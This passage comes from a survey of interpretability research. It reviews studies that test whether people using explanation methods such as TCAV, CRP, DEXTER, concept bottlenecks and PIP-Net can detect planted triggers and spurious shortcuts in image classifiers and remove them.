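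In the other challenge, entrants tried to identify four more secret triggers in the network without a list of options. They could use any method, and they knew that the triggers were natural objects and which label each one produced.

| Entry | Spoon (label: lawn mower) | Carrot (label: drum) | Chair (label: coho salmon) | Potted plant (label: punching bag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Correct | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
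| Prototype Generation | Correct | Correct | Correct | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Correct | Basket | Correct | Correct |
| TextCAVs | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| RFLA-Gen2 (Yun and co-authors) | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right. Three of the five wrong guesses were related to the class label, since barrels and baskets are shaped rather like drums and boxing gloves go with punching bags. Someone examining a suspicious class has to tell the planted cue from everything the network legitimately connects with that class, which is harder without a list that contains the planted cue.

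TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson, is a version of TCAV that needs no example images. It uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as vectors in the same space. A linear layer converts these vectors into the activations of the network under study, so a word such as "carrot" is enough to produce a concept vector. The rest of the method works like TCAV.

This makes it easy to test a very long list of words. Nicolson had a language model write the list, then ranked the words by how much more strongly the altered network responded to them than an unaltered ImageNet network did. The main obstacle with TCAV is that the user has to think of the cue. This method removes that obstacle, but the language model still has to include the cue in its list.

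Both entries that found all four secret triggers compared the altered network with an unaltered one. This is reasonable when someone may have tampered with a model and a clean version exists. But if a hospital's only fracture model learned to rely on the scanner, there is no clean version, because the shortcut was in the data from the start. The competition is therefore less informative about shortcuts of that kind. The guesses also came from the teams that built the methods, so they show what specialists can do with plenty of time. The crowd workers never attempted the secret triggers.

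### A black border

The question is simpler when researchers name the cue and ask only whether it matters. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, includes such a study.

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) extends layer-wise relevance propagation to produce a separate map for each concept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network's score for "dog" is 10, with 6 coming from neurons that respond to fur and 4 from neurons that respond to eyes. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes both amounts back to the image and adds them into one map. CRP makes a fur map by passing back only the 6, and an eye map by passing back only the 4. For each concept, the viewer also sees example images from a dataset in which the same neurons contributed most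 to the prediction.

The researchers trained two networks on images with a thick black border. For one, the border appeared only on training images from 30 of the classes, so it could help identify them. For the other, it appeared on every image and gave no information about the class. As a check, they cropped the border off test images, which lowered the first network's score for the class by 31% on average and the second network's by 0.3%.

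Participants saw only images with borders, so they could not work out the answer from the image alone. The 125 crowd workers each saw one kind of explanation, with 25 people in each group. They judged whether the border had affected the prediction in 14 examples, seven from each network. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Average confidence | Average clarity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
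| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| GradCAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| CRP | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |

SHAP estimates how much each region adds to the score by hiding regions in many combinations. People were significantly more accurate with CRP than with any other method, but they rated it the least clear, so asking which explanation was clearest would not have identified the most accurate method. People using Integrated Gradients were the most confident but did no better than guessing. Confidence didn't predict accuracy in the caption experiment either.

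The result shows a concept display succeeding with a cue that has its own place in the picture, a kind of cue that Two4Two lacked. But CRP participants also received more information than the others. Their display contained four concepts, each with a map, example images and a short written label. A program suggested the labels, and the researchers, who knew about the border, refined them where they thought it necessary. If any label described a border or a frame, participants could have named the trigger just by reading it. The study can't separate the effect of CRP's maps from that of the labels. It also had no group without an explanation, although such a group would presumably have scored close to 50%.

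In every group, people judged the network that used the border more accurately than the one that ignored it. With CRP, they were right 89.1% of the time for the network that used the border and 72.6% for the one that ignored it. With GradCAM, they were right 74.9% and 52.6% of the time. GradCAM's maps sometimes marked the border for the network that ignored it, which explains some of the false alarms. The question probably encouraged others, because people could learn from it what to suspect. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this prior knowledge may have affected the outcome and say later studies should examine it separately.

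### Rating a report about gender bias

An explanation can also state the suspected bias in words. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, generate reports about a classifier without using any of its training data:

1. The method searches for the words that, given to an image generator, produce pictures the classifier assigns confidently to a class.
2. A language model writes a caption for each of 50 such pictures.
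3. A second copy of the language model reads the captions, describes what the class seems to depend on, and states whether it is biased.

The researchers trained two classifiers to distinguish faces of people aged 20 to 29 from those aged 50 to 59. They trained one on a balanced dataset and the other on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one, so gender was a shortcut for predicting age. DEXTER generated four reports, one for each age group and classifier.

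One hundred crowd workers then rated every report from 1 to 5 for how well it reflected the presence or absence of gender bias. The reports on the biased classifier averaged 4.20 and 4.10, and those on the balanced one averaged 3.89 and 3.88.

The workers had no baseline reports to rate, either from another method or written from a simple display of the classifier's outputs. In a separate part of the study, they compared DEXTER's pictures with those of an earlier method, but they judged how closely the pictures matched regions in an attribution map, which had nothing to do with gender.

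More importantly, every question told the workers whether the researchers had introduced a gender bias, so they could rate a report highly just because it agreed with the question. A rating of 4.20 shows that workers thought the report was a good description of a bias they already knew about, but not that it would have led them to discover the bias.

The report for the biased classifier and the younger age group lists three possible problems: skin tone, idealised facial features and, last, a "slight focus" on men. The researchers had planted only the last of these. The other two claims could be true of the classifier, or they could come from the image generator or the language model. A reader who didn't know which bias was planted would have three suspicions to investigate. False alarms of this kind lower the ratings only if the workers chose to penalise them.

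A better test would withhold the answer and ask workers to read a report, then either say which of the two classifiers it described or name the most serious bias in it. Their accuracy could then be meaningfully compared with chance.

### Recognising a cue and suspecting one

People usually find it easier to recognise a cue that somebody else has suggested than to suspect one, because to suspect a cue they must think of the possibility themselves. Multiple-choice exams are easier than exams that require written answers for the same reason.

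Suppose a synthesised image for "goose" contains a blurry red shape with pale dots. Someone choosing among eight pictures may pick the strawberry because no other option is both red and dotted. Without the list, the same person might think of a ladybird or a patterned cloth, or take the shape for a flaw in the image. The explanation is equally good in both cases, but the list rules out most wrong answers. The choice would be harder if other options were also red and dotted, so the score depends on the options as well as the method.

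The eight-option question also doesn't test whether people would conclude that the network mistakes forks for cicadas. Participants judged which option the images resembled, and they could do that without knowing that a network was involved. The researchers had already decided that the images came from a faulty network and that the resemblance mattered. A reviewer who saw something like a fork among pictures made for "cicada" would still have to decide whether it was a fault in the network or an oddity of the method.

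The survey could not measure how often people report a trigger where there is none, because every class had one and the list of answers had no "nothing unusual" option. The border study did include an unaffected network, and even with the best explanation, people wrongly blamed the border in 27% of those cases.

Successful recognition is still useful evidence, but the failure with styles is more informative than the successes with patches, because people who can't pick the trigger out of eight options are unlikely to name it unaided. Casper and colleagues add that the network's association with a trigger tends to be unusually strong, which may make triggers easier to find than the faults of real models.

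The secret triggers came closer to testing whether people would suspect a shortcut, because the entrants had no list to choose from. But the entrants knew that a trigger existed, which label it produced and what kind of thing it was. In that sense they knew more than the forewarned participants in the deployment study by Adebayo and colleagues, who knew only which kinds of shortcut were possible.

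Researchers could measure the difference directly by asking each participant two questions. Participants would first describe in their own words anything that the images for a class seem to have in common. Some classes would contain no trigger. Participants would see the eight options only after giving their descriptions. The gap between the two scores would show how much of the success came from the list.

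## Removing spurious concepts from models built to be interpretable

Participants in the trigger studies only had to identify a planted cue, and nobody used their answers to repair the network. Repairing an ordinary network is difficult even for someone who knows the cue, because the cue's influence is spread across many weights. A model that is interpretable by design computes its label from a list of concepts, so a person who notices a shortcut in the list can delete it. Several studies since 2022 have asked people to do this and then measured whether the model improved.

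### How the models compute a label

The networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) use concepts that people specified in advance. Training one requires images labelled with every concept, and few datasets have such labels.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this by converting an existing network. They need only a concept bank, a list of concepts with a vector for each one. The vector can come from example images, as in TCAV, or from running the concept's name through CLIP's text encoder. The concept's score for an image is (f · c) / (c · c), where f is the network's features for the image and c is the concept's vector. A linear layer then takes a weighted sum of the scores.

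Suppose a model has three concepts, with weights of 2 for "hooked beak", 1 for "webbed feet" and 3 for "lake". It labels a picture "waterbird" if the total exceeds 2.5 and "landbird" otherwise. All the numbers are invented.

| Picture | Hooked beak | Webbed feet | Lake | Total | Total without "lake" | Total with the other weights doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull swimming on a lake | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
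| Woodpecker beside a lake | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The woodpecker's total is 0.1 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.9, so the model classifies it as a waterbird. Anyone who reads the weights can see that "lake" has the largest weight and set it to 0. The woodpecker's total then falls to 0.2, and the model classifies it correctly.

But the gull's total falls to 1.8, and the model now classifies it as a landbird, because its feet are under water and a hooked beak alone isn't enough to reach 2.5. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore also tried scaling up the remaining weights to restore the original sum. In this example, the factor is 1 + 3 / (2 + 1) = 2, which makes both labels correct.

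A part-prototype network uses pictures instead of words. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, describe the calculation:

1. The network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each region.
2. It compares every region with each of its prototypes. A prototype is the feature vector of a region in a real training image, such as the head of one particular bird.
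3. For each prototype, it keeps only the best match. If d² is the squared distance between the region and the prototype, the activation is log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, an identical region gives 9.2, and a region with d² = 1 gives 0.7.
4. It adds up the activations, multiplied by weights, to get a score for each class.

A prototype for "gull" that shows a patch of sea plays the same role as "lake" in the example. PIP-Net, which Enouen and Galhotra used, is a later model of this kind.

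### Pruning by machine learning practitioners

Yuksekgonul and colleagues first deleted concepts themselves, already knowing which cue was spurious. They used photographs from MetaShift, a collection that lets researchers choose which other objects appear with a class. In one scenario, every training photo of a table also showed a dog, but the test photos of tables did not. Over ten such scenarios, deleting the cue from the affected class raised accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, and also scaling up the other weights raised it to 75.0%.

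In the user study, which was aimed at machine learning practitioners and researchers, 30 volunteers each worked through nine five-class scenarios. For each scenario, they saw the class names and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class, and chose which concepts to delete. They deleted 3.65 concepts on average and took about 34 seconds per scenario.

The table gives accuracy on the affected class, averaged over the nine scenarios. The second results column is for a hybrid model, which adds a linear layer directly on the network's features to recover accuracy lost in the bottleneck.

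| Treatment | Bottleneck only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Random deletion | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Participants' deletions | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| Greedy deletion | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Fine-tuning on photos without the cue | 82.4% | 85.6% |

Deleting the same number of the ten concepts at random lowered accuracy slightly, so the participants' gain came from which concepts they chose. Greedy deletion also removed the same number, but at each step it deleted the concept whose removal raised test accuracy most, which requires test photos that the participants never saw. Participants achieved about 80% of the gain from greedy deletion. That gain isn't a strict upper limit, because the best single deletion at each step doesn't always lead to the best set of deletions. In two of the nine scenarios, the participants' choices for the plain bottleneck did slightly better than greedy deletion.

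Each of the 30 participants improved the models on average, but only 8 improved every model. This is good evidence that people can pick out unsuitable concepts from a short list of words. But participants had instructions to remove concepts that might hinder generalisation, such as those that seem completely unrelated to the class. Every model had a shortcut, so the study can't show how much people would harm a sound model by deleting concepts it needs.

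### Flagging patches of background

The published version of *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* includes an experiment with lay people. The researchers chose five bird species for which a prototype network depended heavily on the background. The network had two prototypes per species. In each round, ten new participants from Prolific looked at the patches that activated each prototype most and judged whether each patch covered part of the bird or only background. If 80% of them said background, the researchers flagged the patch.

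The researchers retrained the network with a penalty for any prototype that responded to a flagged patch, rather than simply deleting the flagged prototypes. A new group then inspected the result, because the network sometimes found another cue. After the first correction, for example, one species lost its old background prototype but gained one showing a patch of sea. After two corrections, the participants accepted every prototype.

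The average F1 score, which combines how many birds of a species the network finds with how often its label for that species is right, rose from 0.56 to 0.69. Participants needed about six seconds per image and agreed with each other 96% of the time. Such high agreement is unsurprising because the researchers had already decided that background was the problem, so participants only had to judge where the bird was, not what the network should use. The study compared the corrected network only with the uncorrected one, so it's unknown how well flagging patches at random would have done.

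The researchers also tested the method on a planted cue, a coloured square, but without participants. The corrected network matched one trained on images without squares, but it occasionally used water, which was not among the forbidden patches.

### Removal and retraining

The six users in the study by Enouen and Galhotra were computer science graduate students. Each student marked concepts in PIP-Net and post-hoc concept bottleneck models trained on two datasets. The researchers trained each of the four combinations of method and dataset three times from different random starting points, so two students judged every trained model.

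Waterbirds is an artificial dataset of birds on land or water backgrounds. Of its 1,113 training images of waterbirds, only 56 have a land background. The other dataset, a version of MetaShift, contains photographs of cats and dogs, and the shortcut is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

For PIP-Net, students saw the ten patches that activated each concept most and could open three full images. For the post-hoc bottleneck, they saw only words. The researchers then deleted the marked concepts and, separately, tried two ways of retraining. Ordinary retraining continues on the same biased images. The researchers' own method, CBDebug, changes the images' influence in three steps:

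1. It records how strongly each training image activates the marked concepts.
2. It trains a small classifier to tell the real pairs of label and activations from pairs with shuffled labels. If the classifier gives an image a probability η of being a shuffled pair, the image gets the weight η / (1 − η). An image that breaks the usual pattern, such as a waterbird on land, looks more like a shuffled pair and counts for more.
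3. It alters some of the images with low weights by pasting in patches of a marked concept or blending in a picture of it. The label stays the same, so the concept becomes a less reliable guide to the class.

Before weighting, 95% of waterbirds had a water background. Weights based on one student's marks averaged 7.1 for waterbirds on land and 0.6 for waterbirds on water, so images with water backgrounds made up about 61% of the total waterbird weight.

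The table gives accuracy on the worst group of images.

| Model and dataset | Original | After deletion | Deletion and ordinary retraining | Deletion and CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

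Deleting concepts from PIP-Net helped slightly, by about as much as the results varied between sessions. Deleting them from the post-hoc bottleneck considerably reduced performance on the worst group in both datasets. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the bottleneck, which uses far fewer concepts than PIP-Net, had relied on the shortcut at the expense of useful concepts. This happened in the gull example, where the remaining concepts were too weak to support the right label.

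Deleting concepts raised the accuracy of post-hoc bottlenecks by ten points in the 2022 study. One likely reason for the difference is that those participants removed fewer than four concepts from a single class in a five-class model, while the students could mark any of the words the model used to separate only two classes.

Retraining on the same images sometimes brought the shortcut back. The post-hoc bottleneck for Waterbirds had used "harbor" and "lake", and after ordinary retraining "water" was among its strongest concepts for waterbirds. CBDebug gave the best result in every row of the table, but its results for that Waterbirds model had a standard deviation of 16 points, so the size of the gain there is uncertain.

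### How much the students contributed

The researchers report how often the two students who judged the same model agreed, but not how often the students' marks matched a list of truly spurious concepts. Agreement was 97.9% on Waterbirds and 82.4% on MetaShift for PIP-Net, and 51.4% and 44.8% for the post-hoc bottleneck. The researchers do not explain how they calculated these figures. If they counted every concept that both students treated the same way, two people tossing a coin for each concept would agree about 50% of the time. If they counted only the overlap between the two sets of marks, 50% would indicate stronger agreement.

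Some of the concepts are hard to judge. The strongest ones for "cat" included "curled tail" and "long whiskers", but also "bookcase" and "mouse". A student would have been right to mark "bookcase" as spurious, because it suggests an indoor photograph, but it is less clear whether "mouse" should be marked.

The instructions told students that the models suffered from shortcut learning, gave wolves on snow as an example, and asked them to flag spurious concepts. For the post-hoc bottleneck, they also said that the researchers had added potentially spurious concepts to the concept bank. The bank combined general terms for scenery, objects and materials with animal features such as "hooked beak" or "floppy ears", so students could have sorted many of the words by kind without thinking about the model. The study therefore tests whether forewarned people can recognise a shortcut that is already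 on the list, which is easier than suspecting one without a prompt.

The researchers mixed the lists because the general list had no concepts that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds well. A model built on that list alone might have used only spurious concepts, and students would have deleted all of them.

A test with a language model suggests that marking words as spurious required little understanding of the classifier. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the classification task and asked whether each word was spurious, explaining that background scenery and co-occurring objects usually are. Using the language model's marks, CBDebug reached a worst-group accuracy of 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on MetaShift, against 51.9% and 89.3% with the students' marks. Given the variation between sessions, these results are about equal. The language model was given no images or weights, so general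 knowledge about birds, cats and dogs was enough.

For PIP-Net, the researchers also tested Learning from Failure, which reweights training images automatically without anyone marking concepts. Its worst-group accuracy was 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift, slightly better than deleting the concepts that students had marked. CBDebug did better still, by 4.0 and 1.3 points, though both differences are smaller than its variation between sessions. The study had no condition with randomly marked concepts, so it can't separate the effect of the students' choices from the effect of the retraining method. The 2022 study could separate the two for deletion because it included random pruning.

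### Concepts missing from the bank

People can delete only the concepts that are in the bank. If the example model also relied on a photographer's watermark, a person would still see only "hooked beak", "webbed feet" and "lake" in the list. A plain bottleneck could use the watermark indirectly if it happened to raise one of those three scores. A hybrid model could use it through the extra layer, which has no concepts to inspect. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues deleted known cues and rescaled the weights, the plain bottleneck gained 9.3 points and the hybrid only 5.8, probably because information about the cue remained in the extra layer.

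The concept banks in the 2022 study may have lacked some of the planted cues. The researchers built each bank from the parts, properties and categories of the five classes listed in ConceptNet, a database of everyday relations between things. The planted object was not one of these classes in any of the nine scenarios. For example, the task with cats on keyboards covered beaches, buses, airplanes, keyboards and birds, so "cat" may not have been in the bank. Participants may instead have deleted animal words that entered the bank through "bird".

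The results partly fit this explanation. In the hybrid model, the participants' deletions raised accuracy by 27 points for keyboards but did not raise it for paintings, which always appeared with a lamp in training. However, accuracy for cars in snow rose by 17 points, although no other class in that task has an obvious connection with snow.

Like TCAV, a concept bank covers only the concepts that somebody supplies. Models that learn concepts from the data don't have this limit. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023) tested PIP-Net on fractures and skin cancer and found that prototypes showing unwanted text in X-rays were easy to identify. A person could then disable them. But a prototype is an image patch, so it may not show clearly that a model relies on a property of the whole image, such as blur.

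### Concepts that don't match their names

Deleting "lake" removes the shortcut only if the score called "lake" measures lakes and no other score does. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a detector for "wings" trained on images in which wings always appear against a blue background. The detector may respond to the background even though people labelled the wings correctly, and someone reading the list of concepts would have no reason to delete "wings".

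To test whether a concept name means the same thing in different models, researchers trained five models independently with the same concepts, then combined the concept detectors of one model with the final layer of another. The combination should work about as well as the originals if "red" means the same in every model. Otherwise, the final layer will be using scores for a different concept than the one it was trained on.

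On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes, swapping lowered accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%. On artificial images of coloured shapes, the researchers also varied the weight that training gave to correct concepts relative to correct labels. At full weight, accuracy was 100% before and after swapping. At a hundredth of that weight, the original models still had 99.6% accuracy, but the swapped ones had 20.5%, about chance for five classes. The concept scores agreed with the true concepts only 51.6% of the time, also close to chance. Someone who deleted "red" from one of these original models could not know what they had removed or detect the problem from its high accuracy.

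A successful swap doesn't guarantee that the detectors' names are right, however. If every model learns from the same photographs, every "wings" detector may respond to the same blue background, making the detectors interchangeable but all wrong in the same way. On the bird photographs, swapping reduced performance only slightly, which shows that the detectors agreed with one another. They also matched the attribute labels 95.7% of the time on photographs like those they learned from. Neither result would reveal a background that always accompanies an attribute.

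These experiments had no human participants and used networks trained on concept labels, unlike the post-hoc bottlenecks that people edited. Post-hoc concepts may be less accurate still. In one comparison in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, concepts recovered from an ordinary network had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true values, while those from a network trained to predict them had 0.84. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts, such as the bluish-white veil that dermatologists look for in skin lesions.

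Some of the concepts left after the students' corrections look doubtful too. After CBDebug, the strongest concepts for waterbirds included "orange wings", "orange eyes" and "orange nape". All three describe parts of a bird, so students had no reason under the instructions to delete them, but orange is not an obvious feature of gulls or albatrosses. The scores may reflect something else in the pictures.

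PIP-Net avoids part of this problem because it shows the patches that activate a concept instead of naming it. This may be one reason students agreed so much more about its concepts. But a patch can still contain more than one thing. If it shows a gull's belly and the water beneath it, the viewer has to guess which one the model responds to, as participants in the Two4Two experiment had to with highlighted animals.

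## What participants wrote about the cues they missed

Some experiments recorded what participants wrote or said, as well as whether they found the cue. These comments give some idea of how people who missed a cue were reasoning.

In the Two4Two study, participants had to justify every "relevant" or "irrelevant" answer in writing. Two annotators read the justifications and labelled whatever kinds of reasoning they came across. They then agreed on a smaller set of labels, called codes, and went through the answers again using only those. Sixt and colleagues give counts for some of the codes:

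| What participants wrote | Group | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| They were unsure about their answers | All | 71 |
| They took the network's certainty into account | Sorted grid | 51 |
| They expected a highlight to cover a relevant feature completely and consistently | Concepts | 38 |
| They referred to how often they had seen evidence for a feature | All (20 from concepts) | 35 |
| They noticed a slight change in the background | Counterfactuals | 21 |
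| They were confused by an easy image in the "unsure" column | Not stated | 14 |

The counts are probably too low, because participants may have reasoned in these ways without writing it down. The researchers do not report how often the annotators agreed on the codes. For two of the most interesting errors, expecting a rule without exceptions and confusing colour with shape, the researchers give example answers but no counts.

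### Rules and tendencies

In all three groups, some participants expected a rule to hold for every image. One person with the sorted grid rejected colour because both Stretchies and Peekies could be blue. Sixt and colleagues call this deterministic reasoning and report that most people who used it failed to find the colour bias. Others reasoned probabilistically. One person with counterfactuals wrote that Peekies were more likely to be blue, and that this might help the system decide even though it was not always true.

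Suppose a display contains 20 blue animals, 14 of them Peekies, and 20 red animals, 6 of them Peekies (invented numbers). A reader who expects a deterministic rule finds one blue Stretchy and concludes that colour is irrelevant, while a reader who expects a probabilistic rule compares the proportions of Peekies, 70% and 30%, and concludes that colour may matter.

The probabilistic reader has the harder task, because they must tell a tendency from chance. Even if colour were unrelated to the class, 14 or more of the 20 blue animals would be Peekies about 6% of the time. The reader has to count the animals of both colours, and do the same for several properties at once.

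A blue Stretchy is also no evidence that the network ignores colour. Suppose that positive scores mean Stretchy, that clearly outward legs add 3 to the score, and that a blue body subtracts 1. The total is 2, so the network labels the animal a Stretchy although its colour counted towards Peeky. A network that uses both cues will produce many such cases. The legs separate the two animals in almost every image, so people who expect a cue to hold in every image can still find them. This may be why people with the sorted grid recognised the legs more often than the colour.

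The 14 participants who were confused by the "unsure" column had seen an animal whose legs clearly identified it, and wondered why the network was uncertain. Such an image can be a useful clue, because if the legs are clearly Stretchy's and the score is still close to the middle, some other property may be affecting it, as a blue body would. The column heading may also have confused them. Only 4% of the leg scale is truly ambiguous, so if the column held the middle fifth of all images, a careful viewer could have classified most of its animals by their legs.

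### Highlights and faint changes

Many people in the concept group expected the highlights to trace the relevant feature. One wrote that if the legs mattered, the system should have highlighted only the legs and the nearby part of the spine. That would be a sensible way to read a map of what drove a prediction, but these highlights marked where a discovered concept was active. The method does not ensure that a concept matches one of the five properties in the questionnaire.

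Another participant saw rows where the highlight covered the animal but not the background and concluded that the reason could be colour, shape or rotation, which is as much as anyone could infer from the picture.

Twenty people in this group wrote about how often they had seen evidence for a feature. Counting is a good way to find a tendency in a grid of labelled animals, but a count of highlights shows only how often a region was marked, which may partly explain why so many people called the background relevant.

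In the counterfactual group, 21 people noticed a slight background change, and they disagreed mainly about whether it was large enough to matter. Of these, 9 decided it was too small, and the other 12 judged the background relevant. Two of the 21 described the change in similar terms, as subtle or slight, but gave opposite answers. The 29 people who saw no change were scored the same on this question as the 9 who saw it and dismissed it.

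### Stated reasons and causes

The written answers show how participants justified their choices, but not whether the reasons they gave led to those choices. A participant who already thought colour was irrelevant still had to write something, and could easily find a blue Stretchy in the grid to cite.

The code for deterministic reasoning also partly overlaps with the wrong answer. A person who writes that colour can't matter because both animals come in blue has already said that colour is irrelevant, so it is unsurprising that most people with this code missed the colour bias. A more informative study would teach a random half of the participants, during the tutorial, that a cue can matter even when some images contradict it. If that half found the colour bias more often, expecting cues to have no exceptions would be a cause of the failure.

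The counts also probably leave out the most confused reasoning, because the researchers had used the same justifications to remove people who seriously misunderstood the task.

### Dog breeds: the labels or the maps

In the 2020 dog-breed study, participants explained each rating by choosing one of four reasons or writing their own. They mostly cited the predicted labels when rating networks with random labels or a reset final layer, and when the network had never seen the breeds shown. Adebayo and colleagues drew largely on these answers to conclude that people relied on labels more than on attribution maps.

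Participants gave different reasons for the network with planted backgrounds. With each of the three kinds of map, most said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. They probably found little wrong with the labels, because the researchers tested this network on pictures that also had the planted backgrounds. This supports the view that the maps, not the labels, lowered its ratings with Gradient and SmoothGrad. Participants seem to have used whichever source, labels or maps, showed that something was wrong.

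However, a majority gave the same reason with Integrated Gradients, and as a group they rated this network slightly higher than the normal one. Most of them had noticed that the map didn't match their expectations, but that did not lead them to reject the network.

The ready-made reason is also vague, because a participant could choose it if the map marked the canyon behind a beagle or if the map was a scatter of dots with no obvious pattern. Only a participant who noticed the canyon would have found the shortcut. Even for the normal network, only 30% of participants with Gradient and 40% with SmoothGrad said the map had highlighted what they expected, so most people did not give a map that looked right as the main reason for their rating.

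### Practitioners looking for bugs in a bird classifier

Asking people to think aloud can avoid some of the problems with written justifications, because participants describe their reasoning while they work, before they have a final answer to defend. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, did this with 18 machine learning practitioners in one-hour sessions. Six had built at most one image model, five had less than four years of experience with such models, and seven had more.

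The participants took over a classifier for ten bird species from a fictional intern and had to decide whether it was ready to deploy and, if not, what needed fixing. The researchers had planted several faults in its training data. Every training picture of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no pictures of other species did. Some test pictures of this woodpecker had no cactus, so the classifier made visible mistakes. It also recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them, but the test pictures had water too, so it labelled them correctly.

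Participants worked with an interface that combined several kinds of help:

- A confusion matrix, which is a table showing how often the classifier gave each label to each species.
- SmoothGrad maps for individual images.
- Lists of features in words, such as "cactus", with figures for how often the classifier used each one. The researchers compiled these from crowd workers' descriptions of the highlighted areas.
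- A page describing how experts tell the birds apart.
- A search function for features.

Participants identified 3.5 faults with suitable corrections on average, and the most successful found seven. The researchers gave half a point for a fault that was described well but had no suitable correction. They left three experienced practitioners out of their plots because they found fewer than two faults and did not approach debugging in the way the interface assumed. It is unclear whether the average includes them.

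Participants mostly began with the mistakes in the confusion matrix. The researchers report that, unless prompted, people often did not consider that the classifier could depend on the wrong feature for a species it classified accurately, although some found such a fault by accident while investigating a visible mistake. Others noticed a surprising word in the feature lists, such as "water".

Reviewers who start from the wrong labels have no reason to examine the right ones. This is a serious weakness in a search for shortcuts, because a model that relies on one can still do well on ordinary test images, as the hip-fracture model did. Some participants also assumed that whatever a map highlighted on a correctly labelled image must be a legitimate feature. Water highlighted around a correctly labelled merganser would then seem legitimate. Participants reconsidered when the researchers warned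 them about this assumption.

Other errors arose because participants formed a theory from a few images and did not test it. One decided the classifier was biased towards colour for most species, looked at more pictures that seemed to confirm this, and stopped searching for other faults. The search function would have helped people test such theories, but only half of the participants used it. Three said it is most efficient for someone who already knows which features tend to cause trouble, and one of them wanted to use it to look for parts of a pacemaker in X-rays. Like TCAV, the search function mainly helps people who already suspect a particular feature.

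The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how many of the faults people would have found from the confusion matrix and the pictures alone. The researchers discussed four failures with every participant after free exploration, so the average partly reflects faults they had drawn attention to.

### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists working with a table of census records instead of images. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For 10% of the high earners, the researchers had replaced the person's age with 38, the average in the dataset, as people often do to fill in missing values. This created a shortcut, because the replacement alone made an age of 38 predict a high income.

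The researchers observed 11 data scientists from a large technology company, who each used one of two tools. One tool builds a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and lets a person look at every curve. The other uses SHAP to divide the credit for a prediction among the features. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise, including the altered ages, and asked a question about each.

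Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed anything wrong with the ages, even though they were asked directly about the relationship between age and income. The researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further. Only one participant noticed that three employer categories were the same category under different names. On average, participants found fewer than three of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

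One participant saw the spike at age 38 in the explanation but took it as a fact about income instead of a possible fault in the data, remarking that the chart "clearly shows it... makes sense". This response would have counted as a success in a study that measured only whether people noticed the spike.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. They showed some people real charts and others charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged charts had less confidence in the model, but they found the explanations about as reasonable as the others did and were about as willing to deploy it. Overall, about two-thirds of respondents gave a favourable deployment rating.

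One participant who saw rearranged charts wrote that the charts helped in drawing reasonable conclusions about the model, and explained why a college education, a full-time private-sector job and marriage would indicate a high income. Those reasons are plausible for real people's incomes, but the charts misrepresented how much the model relied on each feature. People can evidently write a sensible justification for a wrong explanation, which is a reason to be cautious about the written answers in the image studies too.

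Participants with more machine learning experience were less confident in the explanations and the model, and they gave lower deployment ratings. The correlations between experience and confidence were weak, at −0.17 for the explanations and −0.27 for the model.

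## Measuring without participants whether an explanation reveals a shortcut

When people miss a shortcut, they may have overlooked evidence of it in the explanation, or the explanation may have contained none. Ratings and written comments can't distinguish these two cases. Researchers can tell them apart without participants by comparing the explanations of a model that relies on a shortcut with those of a model that doesn't. Adebayo and colleagues did this alongside their deployment study, using the same planted tag, stripe and blur.

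### Three similarity measures

For attribution maps, the researchers measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM). It gives 1 for two identical images and a value near 0 for two unrelated ones. They used it in three ways:

- The known-cue measure compares the spurious model's map for an image containing the cue with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value means that someone who looks at the right image will see the cue highlighted.
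- The clean-image measure compares the maps of the spurious and the normal model for an image without the cue. This imitates a reviewer who doesn't know about the cue and looks at ordinary images. A high value is bad, because the spurious model's maps then look like those of a sound one.
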